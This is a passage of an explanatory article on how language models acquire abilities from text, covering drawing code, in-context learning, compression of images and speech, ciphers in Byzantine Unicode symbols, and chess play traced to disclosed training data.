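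MIT CSAIL's own account of the work, *Understanding the visual knowledge of language models*, overstates this result by claiming that the drawings beat other sets of computer-made images. They beat two simple sets but lost to images from a collection of hand-written programs, which gave 44.8%. Combining the drawings with those images gave 46.0%. According to the same account, the team had no access to the language models' training data, so it couldn't trace where their visual knowledge came from.

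### Which text teaches a model about images

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, could trace it further because they trained the language models themselves. Each of the 16 models had 3 billion weights and was trained on 30 billion tokens of text from a single source, such as code, law or food. They then connected each model to the same vision encoder, a network that converts images into input for a language model, and gave all of them the same training on images and instructions.

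The models that did best on tests of counting and spatial relations, scoring above 42%, were trained on code, mathematics and academic writing, or on texts rich in visual description, such as writing about art and food. In further experiments, a small amount of visual description was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Visual reasoning kept improving as the share of reasoning-heavy text grew. The ability to recognise what is in an image came from a broad range of text and depended more on the vision encoder and later training.

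Code may therefore teach a model something useful about space as well as the syntax of drawing programs. The evidence is indirect, because every model had trained on more than a million images before the tests. The scores measure how well different texts prepare a model to use images, rather than what it could have drawn before seeing any. Han and colleagues also used only one random seed, so small differences between sources could be due to chance.

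### Why code may be easier than characters

SVG is a text format that describes an image as a list of shapes. Inside an SVG file, these lines draw a house much like the one made of characters:

```
<g fill="none" stroke="black">
  <rect x="0" y="0" width="90" height="40"/>
  <circle cx="30" cy="12" r="4"/>
  <circle cx="60" cy="12" r="4"/>
  <rect x="35" y="25" width="20" height="15"/>
</g>
```

In drawing code, each shape has its own coordinates. To move a window sideways, a model changes one number, whereas in ASCII art it has to move spaces from one side of the `o` to the other. A wrong coordinate misplaces one shape, while a wrong number of spaces shifts everything to their right. The model can also write the parts in any order. The software that displays the file computes which points belong to a circle, so some of the improvement comes from that software rather than the model.

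Training data is another likely reason. Code is plentiful, and its comments and words such as `circle` connect a drawing to what the model has learned about the object from prose. Gwern observed that ASCII art mostly lacks such labels.

If counting columns is the main obstacle, a model should produce much better ASCII art when it writes a program that places characters at given coordinates and prints the grid. If the main obstacle is missing labels, the program would help less, and training on captioned drawings should help more. Captions alone didn't help Qwen3-8B recognise drawings from text, which slightly favours the column-counting explanation, but what helps recognition may not help drawing. Sharma and colleagues didn't ask their models for ASCII art, so even the size of the advantage of drawing by code is uncertain.

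Reading ASCII art and reading graphics code may depend on a common skill. Jia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 across models between scores on ASCIIEval and on a benchmark of questions about graphics programs. But stronger models do better on most tests, so a high correlation would be likely even without a shared visual skill.

A model that draws by writing code still cannot see the image its code produces. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes models that write valid and plausible drawing code but make things up and lose coherence over long outputs, partly for this reason. The paper proposes rendering the code and using the image as feedback in training, and reports that this makes the drawings more precise. A model trained this way has learned from images as well as text, so its drawings are weaker evidence of what models can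 learn from web text alone.

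## Sequences the corpus does not contain

Language models can continue sequences that nobody had written before the prompt, and large ones can pick up regularities in photographs and recorded speech after training almost entirely on text. People often conclude that a model with an unexpected skill must have seen examples in its corpus, and sometimes they are right, as when GPT-2 completes `cffffcc` with `00`.

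### Learning from the prompt

A model's prediction can depend on information stored in its weights and on information in the prompt. To complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in", it needs a fact from training. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, call this in-weights learning and contrast it with in-context learning, which a line like this one requires:

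```
1 4 7, 4 1; 8 2 5, 2 8; 6 9 3, 9 6; 0 7 2,
```

The continuation is `7 0`, because the rule swaps the first two numbers in each group of three and drops the third. The model can infer this rule from the examples, so it doesn't need to have seen it in training. Its weights must already contain some general procedure for finding such rules, since they don't change while the model reads the prompt.

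The simplest known procedure is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in *In-context learning and induction heads* (2022). It completes repetitions. Suppose the prompt is a row of made-up words, each of them a single token:

```
position        1     2     3     4     5
token           zug   mip   tal   dov   zug
token before    -     zug   mip   tal   dov
```

The mechanism uses two attention heads, parts of the network that copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The first, in an early layer, copies each token's identity to the next position, which gives the bottom row. The second, in a later layer, finds the earlier position whose bottom row matches the current token, `zug`. This is position 2, so the head raises the probability of the token there, `mip`.

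This doesn't depend on what the words mean or whether they have ever appeared together. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, roughly 50 billion times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's first training stage, so a random one has almost certainly never occurred in training.

Models still learn the mechanism for completing repetitions from the corpus. Names recur in news stories, variables in programs, bars in songs and field labels in logs, so completing repetitions lowers the loss on nearly every kind of text. In Huang and colleagues' ranking, a feature that does this would have a very high utility. Mirchandani and colleagues also cite experiments in which in-context learning emerged from training data with a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as in natural language. It emerged in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but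 not necessarily in older recurrent networks.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives a related example with a richer pattern. If a prompt contains two series of words in which the vowel changes from *i* to *a* to *u*, followed by `crick, crack`, the most likely continuation is `cruck`, even if the corpus doesn't contain that series. The corpus does contain many lists whose entries all follow one pattern, and the model can learn from these that the next entry will probably follow it too.

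### Turning a predictor into a compressor

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, looked for this ability in images and speech, which are very unlike text. They turned language models into lossless compressors, which shorten a file so that the original can be recovered exactly.

The method, arithmetic coding, represents a whole message as one number between 0 and 1. Take a drum part written with three symbols, `x`, `-` and `o`, and suppose we want to send `x-o`. At each step the model's probabilities divide the current range among the symbols, and the coder keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that came next. With invented probabilities, it goes like this:

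| Step | Probabilities of `x`, `-`, `o` | Part for `x` | Part for `-` | Part for `o` | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | `x` |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0 to 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.5 | `-` |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | `o` |

The final range runs from 0.3125 to 0.375. In binary, the numbers in it are exactly those that begin 0.0101, so the coder sends `0101`. If the message had ended with the likelier `x`, the range would have been twice as wide and the coder would have needed only three bits, `001`.

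The width of the final range is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the symbols, here 1/16. The number of bits needed is the sum of the model's losses on those symbols, 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. When the ranges don't line up with binary fractions, the code for the whole message is longer by less than two bits. To decode, the receiver runs the same model. The encoded number lies in the part for `x`, so the first symbol is `x`. The receiver then gets the model's probabilities for what follows `x` and decodes the next symbol in the same way, repeating this until the message ends.

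A model's average cross-entropy loss is thus also the average length of its encoded output. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) notes that researchers can estimate compression from the loss alone, without building the coder. It also explains that arithmetic coding has an advantage over FLAC, a standard lossless audio format, because arithmetic coding can use whatever probability distribution the model produces, whereas FLAC's coding step assumes a distribution of one fixed shape.

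### Images and speech through a text model

Delétang and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models with up to 70 billion weights. These models can process only a limited amount of data at a time, so the team cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Each piece was a grey patch of a photograph, 32 by 64 pixels, read row by row, or a fraction of a second of speech from an audiobook. Since the models accept only text, the team halved every byte so that it matched one of the 128 ASCII characters, and stored the lost bit in the compressed file. The model received a string of 2,048 characters that looked like gibberish. The stored bits alone take up 12.5% of the original size, so even a perfect predictor could not have compressed images or speech below that.

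These are the compressed sizes as a percentage of the original, for a gigabyte of each kind of data and without counting the size of the model:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 107.8 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 103.2 |
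| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 108.8 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |

FLAC did slightly better on speech, at 30.3%, when it also worked on short pieces. The paper's abstract reports 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech for the largest Chinchilla model. These figures are lower than those in the paper's results table, but the model beats PNG and FLAC on either set.

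Chinchilla's training text came from websites, GitHub and books. Delétang and colleagues think it is possible but unlikely that it included some images or recordings encoded as text. Web pages sometimes embed small pictures as base64, but these are usually already compressed, and compression removes the regularities between neighbouring pixels that the models relied on here.

Those regularities are simple. Adjacent pixels tend to be about equally bright, and a sound wave rarely jumps far from one sample to the next. A model that detects these patterns in the first few hundred characters can narrow its predictions for the rest. The models seem to have done this, because their compression generally improved over the course of each piece, with no change to their weights.

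The result therefore doesn't show that Chinchilla understands pictures. PNG exploits similar regularities without representing what a picture shows. Delétang and colleagues gave the largest Chinchilla model the left half of every row of a photograph and had it generate the right half. The output was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. (A compressor can also generate data if one treats the continuations it encodes most briefly as the most probable.) On speech, Chinchilla's continuations became repetitive loops.

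The last row of the table is the best evidence that training a transformer on text is not enough to produce in-context learning. Giving every possible byte the same probability would leave a file at 100% of its size. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the image and speech data, so its predictions were much worse than equal probabilities. It had trained on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and presumably kept giving high probabilities to the bytes that would come next in an article. An even smaller version with 800,000 weights did worse on text but better on images (185.1%) and speech (131.1%). More weights helped this kind of model fit Wikipedia but did not help it adapt to other data.

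### Counting the model's own size

A receiver can't decode the file without the model. At two bytes per weight, the figure Delétang and colleagues use, the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. Including the model raises its compressed size for a gigabyte of speech from 21% of the original to about 14,000%. Without the model, Chinchilla's rate on speech is 9.3 percentage points lower than FLAC's best rate, so it would have to compress about 1.5 terabytes of speech to save as much space as the model takes up. In the team's experiments with small transformers on Wikipedia, each amount of data had a best model size, beyond which the extra weights added more bytes than they saved.

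Besides practicality, a good reason to count a model's size as part of the compressed size is that a program containing a copy of the test data could otherwise "compress" it to almost nothing. But compression rates that leave out the model's size are more informative about what a text model can do with unfamiliar data, as long as the test images and recordings were absent from the training text.

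In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model small enough to save more space than it takes up could also compress unfamiliar data well. Their transformers took up 0.8 to 40.3 megabytes, or about 20 million weights at most. The models read raw bytes, so a tokeniser designed for text couldn't put images or audio at a disadvantage. The team trained them on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these, and tested them on a gigabyte of each kind from collections outside the training data.

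These models beat the standard compressors on the kinds of data they had trained on, even when the compressed size included the model itself. The best reduced audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. The models did not beat the standard compressors on kinds of data they had not trained on. Including the model's size can explain only a little of that failure, because a 40-megabyte model adds only four percentage points to the compression rate for a gigabyte of data.

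Training on two kinds of data together didn't help with either kind. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and an equal amount of images or audio. Models this small probably lack the capacity to learn everything, so patterns from images displace some of the patterns from text, as prose displaced tablature in Huang and colleagues' narrow models.

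Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues conclude that small and very large models differ in kind, since the large ones do transfer some ability from text to images and sound. Size is the obvious explanation, and the Chinchilla results support it. The version with a billion weights beat FLAC on speech, but only the larger versions beat PNG on images. However, the two studies also differed in their training text and in how they fed data to the models. Neither study tested models between 20 million and a billion weights, so it's unclear whether the ability appears gradually or at some threshold.

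### Swapping the symbols

Compression experiments show that a large model adapts to unfamiliar data, but only to fairly crude regularities. Mirchandani and colleagues tested more abstract patterns with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about small grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, such as filling in a shape or rotating it, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The team wrote the grids as rows of digits, much like ASCII art. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a post-trained relative of GPT-3, solved 85 of 800 puzzles, while the older text-davinci-001 solved 11.

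The puzzles had been public for years, so the models might have seen some of them in training. To check, the team replaced the digits with random tokens from the model's vocabulary. In one version, every 8 became `falls`, every 6 became `+#` and every 9 became `Chev`. This doesn't change the puzzle, because its rule concerns where the symbols are and which ones match, but no web page contains it in this form. text-davinci-003 still solved an average of 44 puzzles across five random sets of symbols.

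A second experiment suggests that memorisation alone does not explain the other 41 puzzles. The team generated new sequence problems by combining operations such as reversing, swapping and repeating, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Accuracy on these also fell, from 75% to 58%, when the team used random tokens. Arbitrary tokens must therefore make a problem harder, perhaps because `falls` and `Chev` have associations that interfere, or because digits have an order that helps. The proportional drop on ARC was larger, 48% against 23%, and memorisation may account for some of the difference, though the two sets of problems differ in many other ways.

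The digits did help in another of the team's tests. Text-davinci-003 continued a sine wave almost perfectly when the prompt gave its values as whole numbers from 0 to 100. A model has to pick up the shape of the wave from the prompt, but it can rely on its weights for the fact that 51 lies between 50 and 52. Most real uses of a notation probably draw on both the prompt and the weights. To separate the two for music, someone could replace the letters of an ABC tune with arbitrary tokens. A model could still continue the tune's repetitions, but could not use whatever it had learned about cadences in G major.

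The test also depends on how the tokeniser divides the prompt. Many models had scored near zero on ARC in an earlier collection of benchmarks that wrote the digits without spaces. A tokeniser may turn `8686` into two `86` tokens, so a rule about single cells no longer corresponds to a rule about single tokens. Mirchandani and colleagues put spaces between the digits to prevent this. A low score can therefore result from tokenisation even when the model is able to find patterns, and a high score can still come from memory.

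The figures are long out of date as a measure of how well models solve these puzzles, and later models score much higher. Those higher scores are weak evidence of what models learn from text alone, because recent models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and may have practised on similar puzzles. Swapping the symbols would rule out recall of the exact grids, but not the effects of practice.

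### English in Byzantine symbols

In the symbol-swapping tests, the prompt contains everything a model needs to work out the rule, but in a stranger case it doesn't seem to. Erziev (2025), in *À la recherche du sens perdu*, reported that language models could read English instructions after a program had replaced each letter with an obscure symbol from Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The study covered 14 models, among them several versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025) then looked more closely at Unicode's block of symbols for writing Byzantine church music.

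The replacement is a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same distance along the alphabet. Here the alphabet is the whole of Unicode and the distance is 118,784, which is the number of the first character in the Byzantine block. The letter `a` is character 97 in Unicode, so it becomes character 118,881, which is position 97 in the block, counting from zero.

Finke had models decode messages at various distances and told them to reply with only the decoded text, without writing out any reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well at small distances, as expected, since shifts of a few letters are common in puzzles on the web. Its success declined as the distance grew, but at 118,784 its decoding was nearly perfect. Each distance had only six test messages, so the exact rates mean little. A model that got 60% of such messages right would get all six right about one time in 21. The sample is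 better evidence that the model can decode these symbols at all, because it would be very unlikely to produce a whole correct English sentence by luck.

The way tokenisers handle rare characters offers a clue. Computers store a character as one or more bytes, and a tokeniser that has no token for a character falls back on tokens for its bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) points out that such tokens need not be readable as characters on their own. The Byzantine symbols take four bytes each. In o200k, a public tokeniser from OpenAI, the shifted letters become three tokens:

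| Letter | Its number | After the shift | Last byte | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 97 | 118,881 | 161 | 43120, 223, 94 |
| `b` | 98 | 118,882 | 162 | 43120, 223, 95 |
| `c` | 99 | 118,883 | 163 | 43120, 223, 96 |
| `z` | 122 | 118,906 | 186 | 43120, 223, 119 |

The first two tokens are always the same, and the third goes up by one with each letter, except at `m`. A model can ignore the first two and treat the third as a letter in a simple substitution code. Finke finds ignoring the first two less mysterious, because a numbered list requires something similar. It is harder to explain how a model comes to connect bytes 161 to 186 with the letters `a` to `z`.

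The consecutive token numbers can't explain why Claude speaks Byzantine music notation. A model uses each number only to look up a list of learned values, so shuffling the numbers before training would make no difference. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* acknowledges this and calls the run of numbers only a vague hint. Anthropic also keeps Claude's tokeniser secret, so nobody outside the company can check whether it splits the symbols the same way.

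Daniel Paleka offers another conjecture, based on each last byte being exactly 64 higher than the number of its letter. If a model has learned the byte values, it might treat the two constant tokens like a control key that shifts what follows by 64. Erziev's more general hypothesis attributes part of the effect to accidental correlations that tokenisation creates.

Another, more ordinary source could be Chinese and Japanese texts, which sometimes use wide Latin letters that fill the same space as a Chinese character. The last bytes of the wide capitals `Ａ` to `Ｚ` also run from 161 to 186. Where a tokeniser splits these letters into bytes, a model could learn from the surrounding text which byte goes with which letter, and might then apply this to any Unicode block whose last bytes line up in the same way. If so, the training text need not contain any English sentences in Byzantine symbols.

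*Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* reports that distances one or two larger don't work. This suggests that the weights store a particular correspondence, because if the model solved the cipher afresh each time, by trying substitutions until one gave sensible English, a distance one larger should be about as easy. However, GPT-4o kept some of its ability at a distance one larger, so the explanation may differ between models.

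Models that write out their reasoning don't need a stored correspondence. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, gave several chatbots one short message shifted by 13 letters. OpenAI's Instant 5.2, DeepSeek's V3 and Gemini 3 Pro all decoded it correctly. In its visible reasoning, DeepSeek identifies the cipher and then works through the message letter by letter. A single message in such a well-known shift is a very easy test, but the same procedure would work for a shift that no web page has ever used, provided the model makes no mistakes.

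Whether a model can decode this cipher doesn't show whether it knows Byzantine music. Most signs in that notation tell a singer how far to move up or down from the previous note. The cipher uses only their positions in the Unicode table, so an English sentence becomes a row of signs that no composer chose as a melody. A model could decode it without having read anything about chant, and an expert in chant who didn't know the cipher would see nonsense. To find out what a model knows about the notation, someone would have to give it a real chant in these symbols and ask where the melody rises and falls.

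## What a surprising ability shows about a model

A surprising ability, such as reading English written in Byzantine musical symbols, does not by itself show whether a language model has general intelligence or is only recalling examples from its training text. People tend to infer general intelligence because nobody taught the model the ability, or recall because they assume the training text contained examples. Researchers can check some of the steps these arguments skip, but the best checks require the training text, which only the developer has for most leading models.

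### "Nobody taught it this"

Written out in full, the first argument goes like this:

1. The model can do the task.
2. Nobody trained it to do the task.
3. A model can do a task that nobody trained it for only if it has general intelligence.
4. Therefore the model has general intelligence.

Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* collects examples of surprising abilities from 2023. In one, the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave a GPT model a program that calculates the 83rd Fibonacci number. (In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it.) The model gave the right output. When he asked for the number directly, it got the answer wrong, which suggested that it had run the program rather than repeated something from the web.

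That inference is weak from its first premise, because it's unclear whether the model computed the answer or recalled it. Many web pages list the 83rd Fibonacci number, 99,194,853,094,755,497. A model can recall something after one prompt and fail to recall it after another, so the program may only have been a better cue. A program that started the sequence from 41 and 17 would have been a better test, since hardly anyone would have published that sequence's 83rd term.

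Premise 2 can mean either that no developer set out to teach the task or that the training text contained no examples of it. The argument depends on the second meaning, but people usually have evidence only for the first. For example, OpenAI didn't set out to teach GPT-3 to program, but the web pages it collected for training contained a lot of code.

Premise 3 leaves out the possibilities between recalling an example and being generally intelligent. A model can learn a narrow rule that works on new cases, as the model trained on Karel programs did, and be useless at anything else. It can also pick up a pattern from the prompt alone. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, suggested that training data may have become so diverse that the only principle underlying all of it is that intelligent beings produced it, so a model has to become intelligent to explain it. But training on varied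 data favors thousands of narrow rules as well as general ones, and one surprising skill doesn't show which kind the model has learned.

### "The examples were in the corpus"

The opposite argument has a similar form:

1. The model can do the task.
2. Its training text contained examples of the task.
3. A model that has seen examples of a task can only recall them.
4. Therefore the model is only recalling them.

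Premise 3 is false here. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, large models learned to compare pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. Scientific American describes another case, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on millions of Othello games written as lists of moves. The team used a probe to find the state of the board in the model's internal numbers. When they changed a black piece to a white one in that internal board, the model changed its moves to match, so it was using the board rather than only repeating old games.

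Premise 2 is also ambiguous, because an "example of the task" may be the exact problem or another problem of the same type. The difference is large in chess, where about 119 million different games are possible after three moves by each player, so even a very large collection of games soon runs out of exact matches.

When the corpus is secret, premise 2 is often just an assumption. Whatever a model does, a sceptic can say that something similar must have been on the web, and nobody outside the company can prove otherwise. The first argument has a similar weakness, because its supporters can't show that the examples were absent.

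A model could also combine recall with rules, just as a chess player may know the first ten moves of an opening by heart and then work out the eleventh. It therefore makes more sense to ask what the model can still do when recall can't help than to ask whether a whole ability is recall.

### A model that could play chess

On 18 September 2023, Slatton (2023) reported that OpenAI's new gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess at a rating of around 1800. He had earlier tried to build a chess bot with GPT-4, expecting a rating of about 1000, but failed completely, even when he gave it descriptions of the board and had it write out its reasoning. The new model easily beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting he rated 1700, lost respectably at one he rated 2000, and never tried an illegal move.

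These numbers are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))
```

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player rated 1800 should score 0.64 points per game against one rated 1700, and about 0.91 against one rated 1400.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was a completion model, so it continued text rather than replying to messages as a chatbot would. Nicholas Carlini played chess against it by writing the start of a game record in the usual format, with a header that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and gave them ratings of 2900 and 2800. The model and Carlini then took turns adding moves. He reports that it played remarkably well over a few dozen games, in positions that had never occurred online. This is good evidence that the model wasn't copying whole games, but it doesn't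 show that the model had learned chess from a handful of examples.

How surprising was this? It depended on what the observer believed about the corpus. Suppose someone thought in September 2023 that there was a 10% chance that OpenAI had deliberately added a large collection of chess games to the training text. With such a collection, this person would expect a model to play this well half the time, and without it only 1% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) After hearing Slatton's report, the probability that the collection exists should be

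```
(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.85
```

The strong play should therefore mostly change this person's mind about the corpus. Someone who already knew about the collection would have been much less surprised by the same model.

### What OpenAI had put in the corpus

Three months later, OpenAI published some of the missing information in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper about training strong models on answers from weaker ones. Chess puzzles were one of the paper's tests. GPT-4's pretraining data, according to the appendix, included chess games as lists of moves, all between players rated 1800 or higher.

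OpenAI filtered the games by the players' ratings, so chess wasn't incidental content for GPT-4, and the claim that nobody taught it chess is wrong in both senses of "taught". The appendix doesn't give the number of games or mention GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. That model was probably trained on a similar collection, but this is an inference from how well it plays, which OpenAI doesn't confirm in the appendix.

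The match between the filter's cut-off of 1800 and the model's playing strength of about 1800 may be a coincidence. Slatton's figure came from the settings of a chess program, while the filter used players' own ratings, and different rating systems don't agree. Players above the cut-off are also stronger than 1800 on average.

The puzzles tested how far the models' chess skill extended beyond the games in their training text. That text recorded the moves people had played, but solving a puzzle requires finding the best move. OpenAI gave models from the GPT-4 family the moves leading up to each of 5,000 held-out puzzles, in the same format as in pretraining, and measured how often they found the right reply. Larger models did better without any further training on puzzles. Some of this could still be recall, because the puzzles come from games on the public chess site Lichess, and some of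 those games might also have been in the training text. The disclosed training examples therefore show where the models' chess knowledge came from, but not how the models used it.

### Dynomight's investigation

In November 2024, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight looked at the puzzle again. In the first round, summarised in *rauno's shortform*, 13 language models played the chess engine Stockfish on its easiest setting, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than all the others. According to Dataconomy, the small model llama-3.2-3b lost all 50 of its games, and the much larger llama-3.1-70b did only slightly better, with or without instruction tuning (post-training on examples of following instructions).

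Dynomight proposed four explanations:

- Large enough base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
- GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct trained on more chess games.
- Some transformer designs suit chess better than others.
- Different types of training data compete with each other.

The Llama results already counted against the first explanation alone, because the base model was bad at chess too. One commenter under rauno's post objected that Dynomight had prompted base models with an instruction, which isn't how people usually test them, so they may have been better at chess than they looked. The fourth explanation resembles the ranking in which a model of limited size keeps the most useful features. It would fit well with the second, since a larger share of chess in the training data would make the model more likely to keep features useful for chess.

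Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, a blog entry named after Dynomight's second post, describes later tests in which new prompts made the chat model GPT-4o play almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two changes that helped most were giving GPT-4o three examples of a partial game with a valid next move and having it write out all the previous moves before adding its own.

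Nobody can learn to play chess from three examples, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the ability, and post-training hadn't destroyed it. A question in a chat window looks quite different from a file of chess games. Copying out the moves probably helped because it put a game record directly before the move the model had to predict, as in the text from which it had learned chess.

This explains why GPT-4o had looked weak but not why other companies' models were also weak. Willison attributes the difference between companies to the chess games in OpenAI's corpus. Together, the two explanations fit the evidence well, because a model needs both the training data and a prompt that brings out what it has learned. Testing the data explanation properly would require training the same model with and without the chess games, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with its corpus.

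### Chess in 2025 and 2026

General models have since become much stronger, but mostly by a different route. On the leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, models play each other and chess programs of known strength. Each model receives the current board and the moves so far. These are some of the ratings in November 2026:

| Player | Released | Rating | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
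|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (medium reasoning) | February 2026 | 2037 | 60 | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high reasoning) | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 99.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs | – | 1628 | 537 | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | December 2025 | 645 | 68 | 97.5% |
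| Random legal moves | – | 400 | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | April 2026 | 378 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 | 86.9% |

The scale has no minimum, so ratings can be negative. Many ratings are also imprecise. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's 95% range (2038 to 2449) overlaps with GPT-6 Astra's.

After three years, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is still the best model on the list that doesn't reason in writing before it moves. The models ranked above it work through possible moves first. Developers train that kind of reasoning after pretraining, so these models' results are weaker evidence of what a model learns from chess records than the 2023 result.

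Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* also reports a large improvement between the Gemini 2.5 models and Gemini 3, which led a separate chess leaderboard at the time. Google points to the models' written reasoning, which includes ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. But these phrases are common in web text, and a model could write them without basing its move on them, so the game results are better evidence than the commentary.

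Progress at chess has been uneven. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games, and none of them beat Maia-1100. Some lost to a player choosing moves at random. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, several newer models are well above Maia-1100, but GPT-5.5 is rated only 378 to 523 across its four reasoning settings, compared with 400 for the random player. General intelligence that had "emerged" should not appear and disappear between releases like this.

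### Searching the corpus

The most direct way to check whether a model is repeating its training text is to search that text for the model's output. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made this practical for very large corpora. Its index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there, so finding a string is like finding a word in a dictionary. The index covers 5 trillion tokens, and because each step halves the range, a search takes about 42 steps.

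*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts with an answer from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, finds long passages in it that also occur word for word in the model's training text, and shows the documents that contain them, within seconds. If a model produces a guitar solo that appears in full in one of those documents, the solo can be explained without assuming that the model understands music.

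A match shows that recall was possible. It doesn't show that the model recalled that document, since a model can also arrive at a common phrase or a standard opening by following a rule. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the same content can take a different form. Consider two ways to start a chess game:

```
1. d4 d5 2. c4 e6
1. c4 e6 2. d4 d5
```

Two games can reach the same position through the same moves in a different order, but a text search for one sequence of moves won't find the other. Likewise, a search for a tune in ABC notation would miss the same tune in another key or as guitar tablature.

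To make memorization an unlikely explanation for a model's success, researchers can design a task whose right answer is very unlikely to be in any corpus. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* uses invented languages that combine rare or unknown grammatical features. The researchers described the rules in ordinary English, without sample sentences, and chose rules that conflict with familiar word patterns so that a model following those patterns would make mistakes. Five model set-ups each produced 50 outputs per rule, mostly spread over three wordings of the prompt.

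For every rule, at least one model showed clear signs of following it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models also tended strongly towards familiar language, and the base model in the test, a version of Llama, shifted less than the others in the direction the rules required. These initial results cover a subset of 14 planned rules. They are good evidence against the view that models only repeat strings, but they are not evidence about chess or tablature, where models have to learn the relevant rules from the corpus rather than the prompt.

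Outsiders also can't search a closed corpus. They can search the public web, but the developer may have filtered out the pages they find, or may have bought or written text that was never online. In the chess case, a public search would have found plenty of games but wouldn't have shown that OpenAI had selected some of them.

### Relating success to frequency

A calculator multiplies by 23 as accurately as by 24. If a model does much better with numbers that are common in its training text, it can't be relying only on a general procedure for multiplication.

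In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested whether models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their training data. They used GPT-J and two GPT-Neo models, which were trained on a public corpus, the Pile. In some tests, accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers was more than 70 percentage points higher than on the rarest tenth. Part of this gap may exist because common numbers are easier to work with. Round numbers, for example, appear often in text and are simple to multiply.

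*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examined how a model's accuracy depends on the probability of the correct answer as a piece of text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of Caesar cipher messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one, although the decoding procedure is the same. What GPT-4 learned about likely English text apparently helps when the message makes sense and interferes when it doesn't. But guessing would not decode 13% of the improbable messages, so GPT-4 wasn't relying on that knowledge alone.

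An experiment can go further than these comparisons by changing the frequencies. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well the vocabulary of a corpus matches that of a test:

```
UCE = − sum over the test's words of Q(word) × log2 P(word)
```

UCE stands for unigram cross-entropy, *Q* is a word's share of the words in the test, and *P* is its share in the corpus. If a test is half the word "bishop" and half "knight", and each makes up 1 in 1,024 words of the corpus, the UCE is 10 bits. If both words become twice as common in the corpus, the UCE drops to 9 bits.

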